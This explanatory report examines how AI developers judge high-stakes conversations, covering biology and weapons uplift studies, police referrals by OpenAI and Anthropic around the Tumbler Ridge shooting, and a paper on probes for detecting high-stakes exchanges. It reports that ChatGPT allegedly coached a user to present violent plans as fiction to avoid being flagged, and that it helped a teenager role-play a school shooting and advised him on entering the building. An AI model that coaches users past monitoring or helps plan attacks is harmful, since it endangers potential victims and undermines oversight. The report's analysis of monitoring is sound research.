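Transcripts can't show whether a reader would succeed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 randomly chosen participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had no human guidance, and assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

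Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the models could have hindered them, made no difference or helped substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

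The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

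The details support the idea that uplift depends on the obstacle a person faces. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but in another task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches things that text can't. The trial also shows the risk of estimating uplift without testing it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

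This trial is not evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5, the model in the Journal's investigation, became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that specialized tools released since then make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the things that held participants back. They advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can't give the same assurance about current ones (WDBO). The trial is the best experiment on uplift, but it excluded skilled users, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's statement and don't cover the users who now worry Anthropic most.

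### From past plots to a threshold

A developer that can measure uplift well still has to decide how much is too much. Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to decide this in July 2026 and tried it on an unreleased model. They had 527 people with limited training write attack plans for invented scenarios, which nobody carried out. Some used only a search engine, and some used the model from the start. Others planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

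An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise. Only radiological weapons met these criteria. Yet the experts found expert-level instruction for all four kinds of weapon, in 19% to 69% of the plans written with the model. This is some of the best evidence for the uplift view, because it shows that a model can give expert-quality answers without making people's plans materially better than a search engine would. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

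The framework has a separate reliability test based on historical records. The team searched a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals for those in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. They calculated how often the plotters used one and how often at least 100 people were hurt or killed, and used these frequencies as thresholds. Technical and operational experts separately estimated each new plan's chances, and the team compared the lower of the two groups' averages with the historical frequency.

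| Weapon | Past plots | Delivery: threshold | Delivery: plans with model | Mass casualties: threshold | Mass casualties: plans with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 42 | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |

For nuclear weapons, the team instead used thefts and illicit transfers of material. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of 23 known cases, so the team set the threshold at 17%, the share of cases in which they had not. The experts gave the plans an 8% chance of success.

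Records of real plots are a better basis for a threshold than a number the team simply picks, but they contain few cases. Only three of the 42 radiological plotters used an agent, so one more would have raised the radiological threshold from 7% to nearly 10%. No biological plot in the database had 100 casualties, so the team used the four that had ten or more. Using the lower average of the expert estimates also affects the result. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, just under the biological threshold, while operational experts gave them almost 20%.

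These thresholds are unsuitable for labelling a single conversation. They describe people already plotting an attack, and most people who ask a chatbot about a toxin aren't plotting one. They also apply to averages over dozens of complete plans, while a conversation usually contains only a fragment of one. Most importantly, the reliability test measures how good a plan is, not how much the model improved it. The chemical plans exceeded the historical rate of mass casualties even though the team found no material uplift for chemical weapons. A labeller who used the 3% figure would mark conversations as high-stakes even when the user might have produced an equally dangerous plan with a search engine.

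The framework includes a test for individual conversations, but it is too broad for this purpose. It counts a conversation as instructional if one of the model's replies contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram". At least 96% of the plans written with the model involved such a conversation, but a conversation about chemistry homework would also count.

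The grading method is more useful to a labeller than the thresholds. Experts scored each stage of a plan separately, assuming the earlier stages had succeeded, which keeps attention on the obstacle that an answer removes. A developer could also reproduce the comparison group on a small scale. One specialist would answer the user's question using only a search engine, and another would rate that answer and the model's without knowing which was which. The difference between the ratings would be a rough estimate of uplift for a reference user, though not for the person who asked. Because each exchange needs two specialists, a developer could afford this for a few hundred difficult cases used to train or test a monitor, but not for live traffic.

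## High stakes as a user's intent to act soon

People who define high stakes by intent look at whether the user is likely to hurt someone soon. Suppose a user writes that he has bought a gun and will use it on his former colleagues on Friday, then asks for a plan of their office. Under this definition, his message is urgent even if the model refuses or has nothing useful to offer, because he still has the gun. Under the uplift view, the same exchange counts as low-stakes if the model refuses.

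This changes what a developer has to estimate. The uplift calculation gives the number of deaths that an answer adds. Under the intent view, the developer needs the number it could prevent by acting on what it has read. Let $r_0$ be the chance that the user carries out an attack if the developer does nothing further, $r_1$ the chance if it alerts the police, and $H$ the death toll. A referral then prevents

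$$(r_0 - r_1) \times H$$

deaths on average.

The school threat in the earlier calculation had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in an attack that kills five people. If a police visit halves that chance, one referral prevents 0.025 deaths on average. Referring 200 such users would prevent one attack on average, but the police would also visit 198 people who were never going to attack anyone. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the dispute over referrals comes from different guesses about them.

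Chatbots often answer practical questions regardless of what the user has said about violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users interested in committing an attack and included racist remarks and other cues in their prompts. Eight of ten popular chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, while Perplexity's chatbot helped every time. The researchers tested only the chatbots' answers, not the companies' monitoring, so some of the companies might have flagged real conversations like these afterwards.

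### Threat assessment and the duty to warn

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. The US Secret Service developed it in the 1990s by studying people who had attacked public figures or nearly done so. Few of them had threatened their targets beforehand. The researchers therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one, and advised investigators to look for behaviour such as choosing a target, acquiring a weapon or studying earlier attackers. For example, someone who writes "I'll kill my brother" after a quarrel has made a threat but may not be dangerous. Someone who spends a week reading about school shootings and then asks when a school's east entrance is locked may pose a threat without having made one.

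In a 2002 study, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education examined 37 school attacks. Most of the attackers had not threatened their targets directly, but in about four out of five cases at least one other person had known of the idea or plan. A chat log may now contain what an attacker would once have told a friend, which is a good reason to take such logs seriously. However, the study covered only attacks that had happened, so reviewers can't use it to estimate how many teenagers say similar things and never hurt anyone.

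Psychotherapists had to decide what to do when someone revealed an intent to harm others long before software companies did. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain the student, but they questioned him, found him rational and let him go. About two months later the student killed Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her family. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this can mean warning the victim or telling the police.

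California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The California Supreme Court had already set a similar limit in 1980, in a case about a county that released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a child within a day, but the court ruled that the county had no duty to warn because nobody could have identified the victim in advance. A therapist might have no legal duty to warn anyone about a patient with a gun and a grievance but no named target, even though that patient would worry a threat assessor.

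The comparison with a therapist is also imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question before deciding. OpenAI's reviewers have only what the account's owner typed, perhaps under a false name, though they may have months of it word for word. The psychologist in the Tarasoff case did tell the police, which shows that telling them doesn't guarantee protection.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

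In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The systems scan for misuse, including use that may further violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that the flag was for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

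Human reviewers then read the conversations, and several of them pushed OpenAI's leaders to alert local officials, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs say two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered telling the police, and says the case did not meet its threshold.

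Who made that decision, and why, is still in dispute. Some plaintiffs claim that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this to NPR and said that Chris Lehane, an executive the plaintiffs named, took no part in the original decision (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* summarizes a Mother Jones investigation, which reported that the first account had contained talk of attacking a famous real shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violent situations as fictional to avoid being flagged again. If so, the first account may have given reviewers their clearest evidence, and anyone who read only the second would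 have found it harder to tell whether she was planning violence or writing fiction.

Banning a user is a reasonable response to product misuse, but it does much less to stop someone who may kill people. That person remains free to act, and the ban ends a conversation in which the developer might have seen the danger grow. In this case, the user had a second account that OpenAI could have monitored, but OpenAI failed to connect it with the first before the attack.

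According to the Canadian Press report that CityNews carried in December as *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Nine people died, including Van Rootselaar, and six of the eight victims were children. Early reports put the number of injured at about 25, and Global News later gave 27.

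The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit in March, alleging that OpenAI had known of plans for a mass attack (Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026)). In late April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in a letter that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Victims' families filed seven more suits within days, and survivors filed another 30 at the start of September, as The New York Times reported. British Columbia sued on 21 September. By November OpenAI was asking a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 suits.

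In that request, OpenAI argued that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school. It added that her use of ChatGPT had fallen from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The province and the school district put the account history at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides are evidently counting different things. The absence of any mention of the school matters to the legal question of whether OpenAI could have foreseen this attack. It matters less to whether the user was dangerous, since someone may plan to attack one place and then choose another. The fall in messages is even harder to interpret, because she might have been losing interest in violence or in talking about it.

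Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautions against assuming that a report to the police would certainly have prevented the attack. This caution is fair because nobody knows what the police would have found or been allowed to do in the eight months they would have had, but a referral can be worth making even if it might not succeed.

### Ten cases at OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge decision was part of a wider argument inside OpenAI. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and decide when they should contact the police. According to Mint's summary of the report, the staff came from investigations, operations, product policy and legal. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the usual rate at the time, roughly 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team wanted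 to give users more privacy, reportedly in line with views Altman had expressed internally.

In one case, OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who came home from school and asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT went along with the role-play in sessions lasting hours and advised him on where to enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since.

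A threat assessor would find several warning signs in the Texas case. The teenager apparently had access to a weapon and had chosen a place and victims, with only the timing missing. These facts remain even if the conversations were role-play, but they are harder to interpret, because a person can rehearse an attack in a story or write a horrible story about his own school without meaning any of it. The lack of an attack since then doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders were right, because even if one in ten such teenagers went on to attack, nine would not. For the same reason, the Tumbler Ridge shooting doesn't by itself show that the investigators' judgement was better in general.

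As part of the privacy argument, OpenAI pointed to the distress that a young person and their family suffer when officers arrive unannounced. A visit could also go badly wrong if the police expect to find a gunman, and it may leave the teenager more isolated. Reporting could also affect what other users disclose. People tell chatbots things that they would tell nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If users come to expect that a chatbot may report them to the police, some of those with violent thoughts will stop mentioning them, and the developer will lose both the warning and the chance to steer these users towards help. This effect is plausible, but no figures show how large it is.

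A referral can do much more to an innocent person than distress them. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He may well have been dangerous, but his lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, they could not see whether the chatbot had brought up violence first or encouraged it, which would matter a great deal in judging his intent.

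OpenAI has begun to use measures less drastic than calling the police. According to Constantin, since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun or find a counsellor without starting a criminal case. But this only works for families that have linked their accounts, and it could be dangerous if the parents are among the intended victims, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

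### From "planning" to "risk"

After the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said the banned account had not shown "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". Under the standard OpenAI published in April 2026, the company contacts the police about a user whose chats point to an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. Both versions require the danger to be credible and imminent, but the published standard refers to "risk" where O'Leary referred to "planning".

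OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user who never states the target, means or timing of an attack may still pose a risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. This brings the company closer to threat assessment and away from searching for explicit plans, but it also makes decisions harder to check from outside. An outsider could check whether a transcript contained a target, weapon or date, but two experts could disagree about whether its author was dangerous.

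The contrast may have been somewhat less sharp in practice than in the wording. O'Leary was explaining one decision after the event, and her phrase doesn't fully state the old rule. According to an earlier account of OpenAI's practice, reported by Gizmodo, a reviewer could already refer someone who posed an imminent threat to others, whether or not there was a plan.

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent", and two attacks show how that word can affect whether reviewers intervene in time. According to Harrison Dupré, the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT about his gun's safety catch in his last prompt before the shooting, too late for any human reviewer to act. In Finland, Security Management reports, a 16-year-old worked on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot for months before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. There was time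 to help or stop him, but for most of those months a reviewer would have had trouble calling the danger imminent.

OpenAI says that under its revised rules it would refer the first Tumbler Ridge account, even though the attack came eight months after the ban. Perhaps reviewers would now conclude from the messages of June 2025 that an attack seemed close. Or perhaps "imminent" is now broader than it sounds and includes serious danger with no apparent date.

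Some time limit makes sense because people change their minds, the police have little to act on if nothing is about to happen, and without a limit a developer could report someone for a dark mood. But threat assessment is most useful early, when a conversation with a teacher or a doctor might be enough. If developers report only imminent threats, arrest tends to be the main remedy left.

The office of Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI is now in direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's cybercrime centre and has reviewed past cases, but that it is "premature" to call these steps sufficient (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The Canadian AI Safety Institute is still reviewing the company's practices.

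### Two counts of referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of over 800 a year. That is about 27 times the upper figure in the Journal's report and 53 times the lower one. Some of this increase is probably real, because the company had loosened its criteria, a shooting had shown how much harm could follow a missed case, and dozens of plaintiffs were suing it for failing to make a referral.

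Still, the two counts may not measure the same thing. The estimate of 15 to 30 cases comes from the Journal's account of an internal meeting, while the later count of referrals comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI hasn't explained whether a user it reports to two agencies counts as one referral or two, or whether the total includes old cases it reopened during its review. It also hasn't given a figure for any earlier quarter counted the same way. Even a consistent count could rise because more people used ChatGPT or because a better monitor found more of the same behaviour.

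The count leaves out reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these for the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. No comparable federal duty covers a user who seems to be planning a shooting, so the number of those referrals depends heavily on where each company sets its threshold.

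OpenAI also said that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In both cases police acted after a referral, which is weaker than evidence that a plot was disrupted. Two cases out of more than 200 are also too few to judge the rest by. A rise in referrals could mean that OpenAI is catching more future attackers or sending the police to more harmless people.

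### Anthropic's cases and policy

Anthropic also reports users to the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes three cases from August and September 2026 that began with conversations on Claude, though Anthropic's role is clear in only two.

The best-documented case is from Lee County, Florida. According to the arrest report, a user wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a message the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring passed the conversation to human reviewers, who decided to tell the police. Officers arrested the woman at her home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, dated 30 September, for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. She said she had used Claude like a "diary", and *Anthropic Reports User to the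 Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she apparently didn't know Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote.

In the San Antonio case, someone asked on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted the local police, who arrested a 22-year-old man on a charge of making a terroristic threat. Tom's Hardware does not explain how the FBI learned of the conversation. Three days later, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who made no arrest, and prosecutors brought no charge. Anthropic was judging a threat against its own leader, which is a reason to want an outside opinion.

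The Florida messages look urgent under the intent view because the user named a target and then mentioned a weapon. But the "diary" defence is a serious one, because people usually make threats to frighten somebody, and this user seems to have believed she had no audience. She could have been only venting, or she could have been unusually honest. A threat assessor would want to know which before deciding how dangerous she was.

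The criminal charge falls under a Florida statute that covers threats a person sends or posts in any way that lets another person view them. If only Anthropic's reviewers could view the messages, the monitoring itself may have supplied the audience that the offence requires. A referral meant to prevent violence can thus lead to a conviction for the words alone. In an earlier Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and the court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

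Anthropic's privacy policy, effective from 10 September 2026, permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is much broader than OpenAI's April standard, since the harm need not be imminent and property damage could be enough. But the policy sets out what Anthropic may do with data, whereas OpenAI's standard describes when OpenAI contacts the police, so Anthropic could have a stricter internal rule. Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergency disclosures, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person", and does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

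| Rule | What triggers it | Must the harm be near? | Must there be an identifiable victim? | Is action compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as O'Leary explained the 2025 decision | Credible and imminent planning | Yes | Not stated | No, company policy |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | No | No, company policy |
| Anthropic, privacy policy of September 2026 | Good-faith belief that disclosure is needed to prevent serious harm to people or property | No | No | No, permission only |
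| California law on psychotherapists | A patient's serious threat of physical violence | No | Yes | Yes |

### The law at the end of 2026

One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the husband of a victim, has asked the California court to apply the therapist's duty to OpenAI. The company replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, according to Infobae and Field (2026) in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. This seems a strong answer on the wording of the law. The plaintiffs may do better to argue from the reason for the rule, which is that someone with special knowledge of a danger shouldn't keep it from the person in danger. They would still have to address the requirement of an identifiable victim, since the reported target was a mall and the people who died were at a house and a school.

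OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as free speech. That defence fits a claim about ChatGPT's answers better than a claim that OpenAI's staff failed to act on what they knew. The company has made a similar argument about duty in the Florida State University litigation, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 25 November, it asked the Florida court to dismiss amended versions of the claims against it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

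In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations on 8 December, with limited redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. The ruling did not address liability. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does apply, the Act would be a weak excuse for not alerting the authorities, because it lets companies tell them about an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. On 17 December, Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. If she grants it, a Canadian court may be the first to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the police.

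New American chatbot laws mostly address dangers other than a user's intent to act soon. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find that the common themes are disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and false claims of professional status, but not reporting dangerous users to the police. New York went further for minors in October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Among other things, it stops a chatbot from drawing on what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session (Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026)). A separate monitoring system may well fall outside that rule, which is aimed at the chatbot's own behaviour. If the rule does cover it, developers will find it harder to recognize a teenager whose intentions become clear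 only over several weeks.

Canada may come closer to regulating the decision itself. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. These crises include violence, suicide and self-harm, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Bruno describes the measures as interrupting the conversation and directing the user to human help. That would not necessarily mean telling the police, but critics expect companies to do so anyway. The Epoch Times column *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to act as intermediaries between users and the police.

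British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for a change to the Criminal Code that would go further than the bill in making AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough. Bruno opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a private threshold that nobody outside the company can examine, and would instead have a regulator inspect the evidence that a company's safeguards work. Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules, and companies would have to publish safety plans. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, and neither the Commons nor the Senate had passed the bill (CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*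 (2026)).

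## High stakes as any exchange with serious consequences

A patient who has missed a dose of heart medicine might ask a chatbot whether to take two pills now. A wrong answer could be fatal, so the exchange is high-stakes under the broadest definition, even though the patient means no harm and the answer won't help anyone build a weapon. A labeller using this definition only has to decide whether something serious depends on the conversation, not what the user intends or how much the answer adds to what a library could offer.

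McKenzie and colleagues adopted this definition in a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They wanted a monitor that used little enough compute to run on every exchange. It would flag high-stakes exchanges, and later checks would decide what, if anything, was wrong with them. For example, a second monitor might look for deception by the model, which the researchers consider more critical when the stakes are high. They also chose the concept because high stakes often bring pressure, and models tend to behave more deceptively under pressure.

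The main advantage of this definition for catching misuse is that developers don't have to foresee every kind of harm. A monitor for serious consequences in general might catch a scheme that nobody thought to put on a topic list. But a reviewer learns very little from its flags. A patient, a nurse, a suicidal teenager and a poisoner could all trigger one, and most of them need a good answer rather than an investigation. Their conversations are also among the most private that a developer holds. The researchers warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities or emotional states could make manipulation and surveillance easier.

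### Several wordings of one definition

The abstract of McKenzie and colleagues' paper calls an exchange high-stakes if the text indicates that it "might lead to significant harm". The introduction instead refers to contexts in which a model's actions or outputs "could lead to substantial real-world consequences", such as investment and medical advice. The conclusion describes scenarios where "errors or unintended consequences could lead to significant harm for the user", and their online summary describes situations where "incorrect model outputs could cause real harm".

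These differences matter for misuse. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a gunman when a school's east entrance is locked. The exchange could lead to significant harm, so it fits the abstract. It doesn't fit the conclusion or the online summary well, because the chatbot made no error and the pupils are in danger, not the user. The introduction's wording is the widest, since a substantial real-world consequence needn't be harmful. It would also cover sound advice that rescues a family's savings.

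None of these wordings appeared in the labelling instruction, which contained no definition of "high-stakes" and no worked examples. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that labelled the data, had to use its "prior knowledge" to rate each situation from 1 (extremely low-stakes) to 10 (extremely high-stakes). In the experiments, an exchange therefore counted as high-stakes if GPT-4o gave it a high score.

### From paired situations to labelled messages

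GPT-4o also wrote the training data. When the researchers simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few telltale words distinguished the two, so they generated the data in stages.

GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. The two situations in a pair shared a subject, the kinds of people involved and the factor that determined the stakes. The subjects ranged from espionage to pets, and the 17 factors included permanent harm, financial consequences and too much trust in automated systems. For one pair, the researchers asked for the environment as the subject, teachers and students as the people, and permanent harm as the factor. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with an instruction to make the two messages as similar as possible. The researchers varied the messages' style, tone (casual, overly polite, angry or vulnerable), language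 (English, French, German or Hindi) and length (from about 20 to about 200 words).

| | High-stakes | Low-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A teacher and her students find dead fish on a beach and discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste | A school composting project slows down because the students are losing interest |
| Message | Asks how a coastal community can gather evidence "before irreversible damage to our marine ecosystem occurs" | Asks how an anxious teacher can "reignite student enthusiasm and participation in sustainable practices" |

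Neither user wants to hurt anyone, and the high-stakes user is trying to stop a crime. A monitor based on the intent view or on a list of weapons topics would flag neither message. A monitor trained on such pairs learns to recognize serious situations, of which misuse is only one kind.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reprint another pair of messages. The high-stakes message begins, "Please help us assess the risk of the dam failing. Lives are at stake", while its partner asks for help designing "a park that everyone will love". The wording of the first message makes its label nearly explicit. Worried engineers may well write like this, but a person planning an attack has strong reasons to avoid such explicit wording.

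To make the stakes harder to guess from vocabulary, McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier that used only which words a message contained, then discarded the messages with the most revealing words. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes. They report that a classifier of this kind labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so the two classes differed a great deal in vocabulary. But a similar word-based classifier did much worse than the probes on conversations from other sources, so the probes must have learned something beyond vocabulary.

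GPT-4o scored every message for stakes and for its own confidence, again from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or too low a confidence score. One dropped message was a vague remark about admitting an error to protect "our integrity", which might have been about a school essay or a failing bridge. About 8,000 messages remained, three-fifths of them in English.

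The researchers tested on six existing datasets. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and the researchers again removed ambiguous cases, then balanced each set so that half its examples were high-stakes. The paper is inconsistent about the minimum confidence score for keeping an example, giving 8 in the main text and one appendix but 6 in the appendix on the test sets. If 6 is correct, the test sets contain more doubtful labels than the training set.

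| Test set | Contents | Examples | Two people agree | A person and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Aya Redteaming | Short prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 1,513 | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| ToolACE | Artificial conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 79.5% | 87.2% |
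| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | | | 77.6% | 86.7% |

Half of these collections don't involve a chatbot. A doctor's report, for example, can describe a grave situation, but it contains no user request that a model might answer badly. Such collections test whether a monitor recognizes seriousness across very different kinds of text, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a chatbot's live traffic.

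### How far people agreed with GPT-4o

For the agreement figures in the table, the paper's main contributors rated 20 samples from each test set on the ten-point scale, two people per sample, and then converted the scores to high or low. Two people agreed with each other 77.6% of the time on average, while a person and GPT-4o agreed 86.7% of the time.

The researchers use these figures to defend their labels. They concede that the concept of high stakes is "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent" and that a probe might learn only GPT-4o's interpretation of it. But they argue that this interpretation is close to a human one, because people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, and sometimes more than they agreed with each other.

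A short calculation shows what this pattern implies. Suppose each person departs from GPT-4o's label with probability $e$, independently of the other person. Two people then agree when both match GPT-4o or both depart from it, which happens with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If $e$ is 13.3%, the result is 76.9%, very close to the observed 77.6%. This match counts in the researchers' favour, because it is what one would expect if GPT-4o's labels represented a shared view from which individuals strayed at random.

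However, the sample selection favoured GPT-4o, because it removed the cases in which GPT-4o was unsure but kept those in which only people were unsure. The advantage also nearly disappears on the original ten-point scale, where a person's score differed from GPT-4o's by 1.57 points on average and from another person's by 1.69. On HH-RLHF and Aya Redteaming, people's scores were closer to each other's than to GPT-4o's. The raters had also worked on the project, so they probably understood "high-stakes" more similarly than strangers would.

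On Aya Redteaming, two human raters agreed 58.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points. Labels assigned by coin toss would have agreed half the time. The researchers think that cultural knowledge explains much of the disagreement. One prompt in their test data asks for a funny story about sati, the former practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. A rater who doesn't know the word would see nothing serious in the request. The researchers had kept only cases that GPT-4o had rated as clear, so agreement on the discarded cases would probably have been lower.

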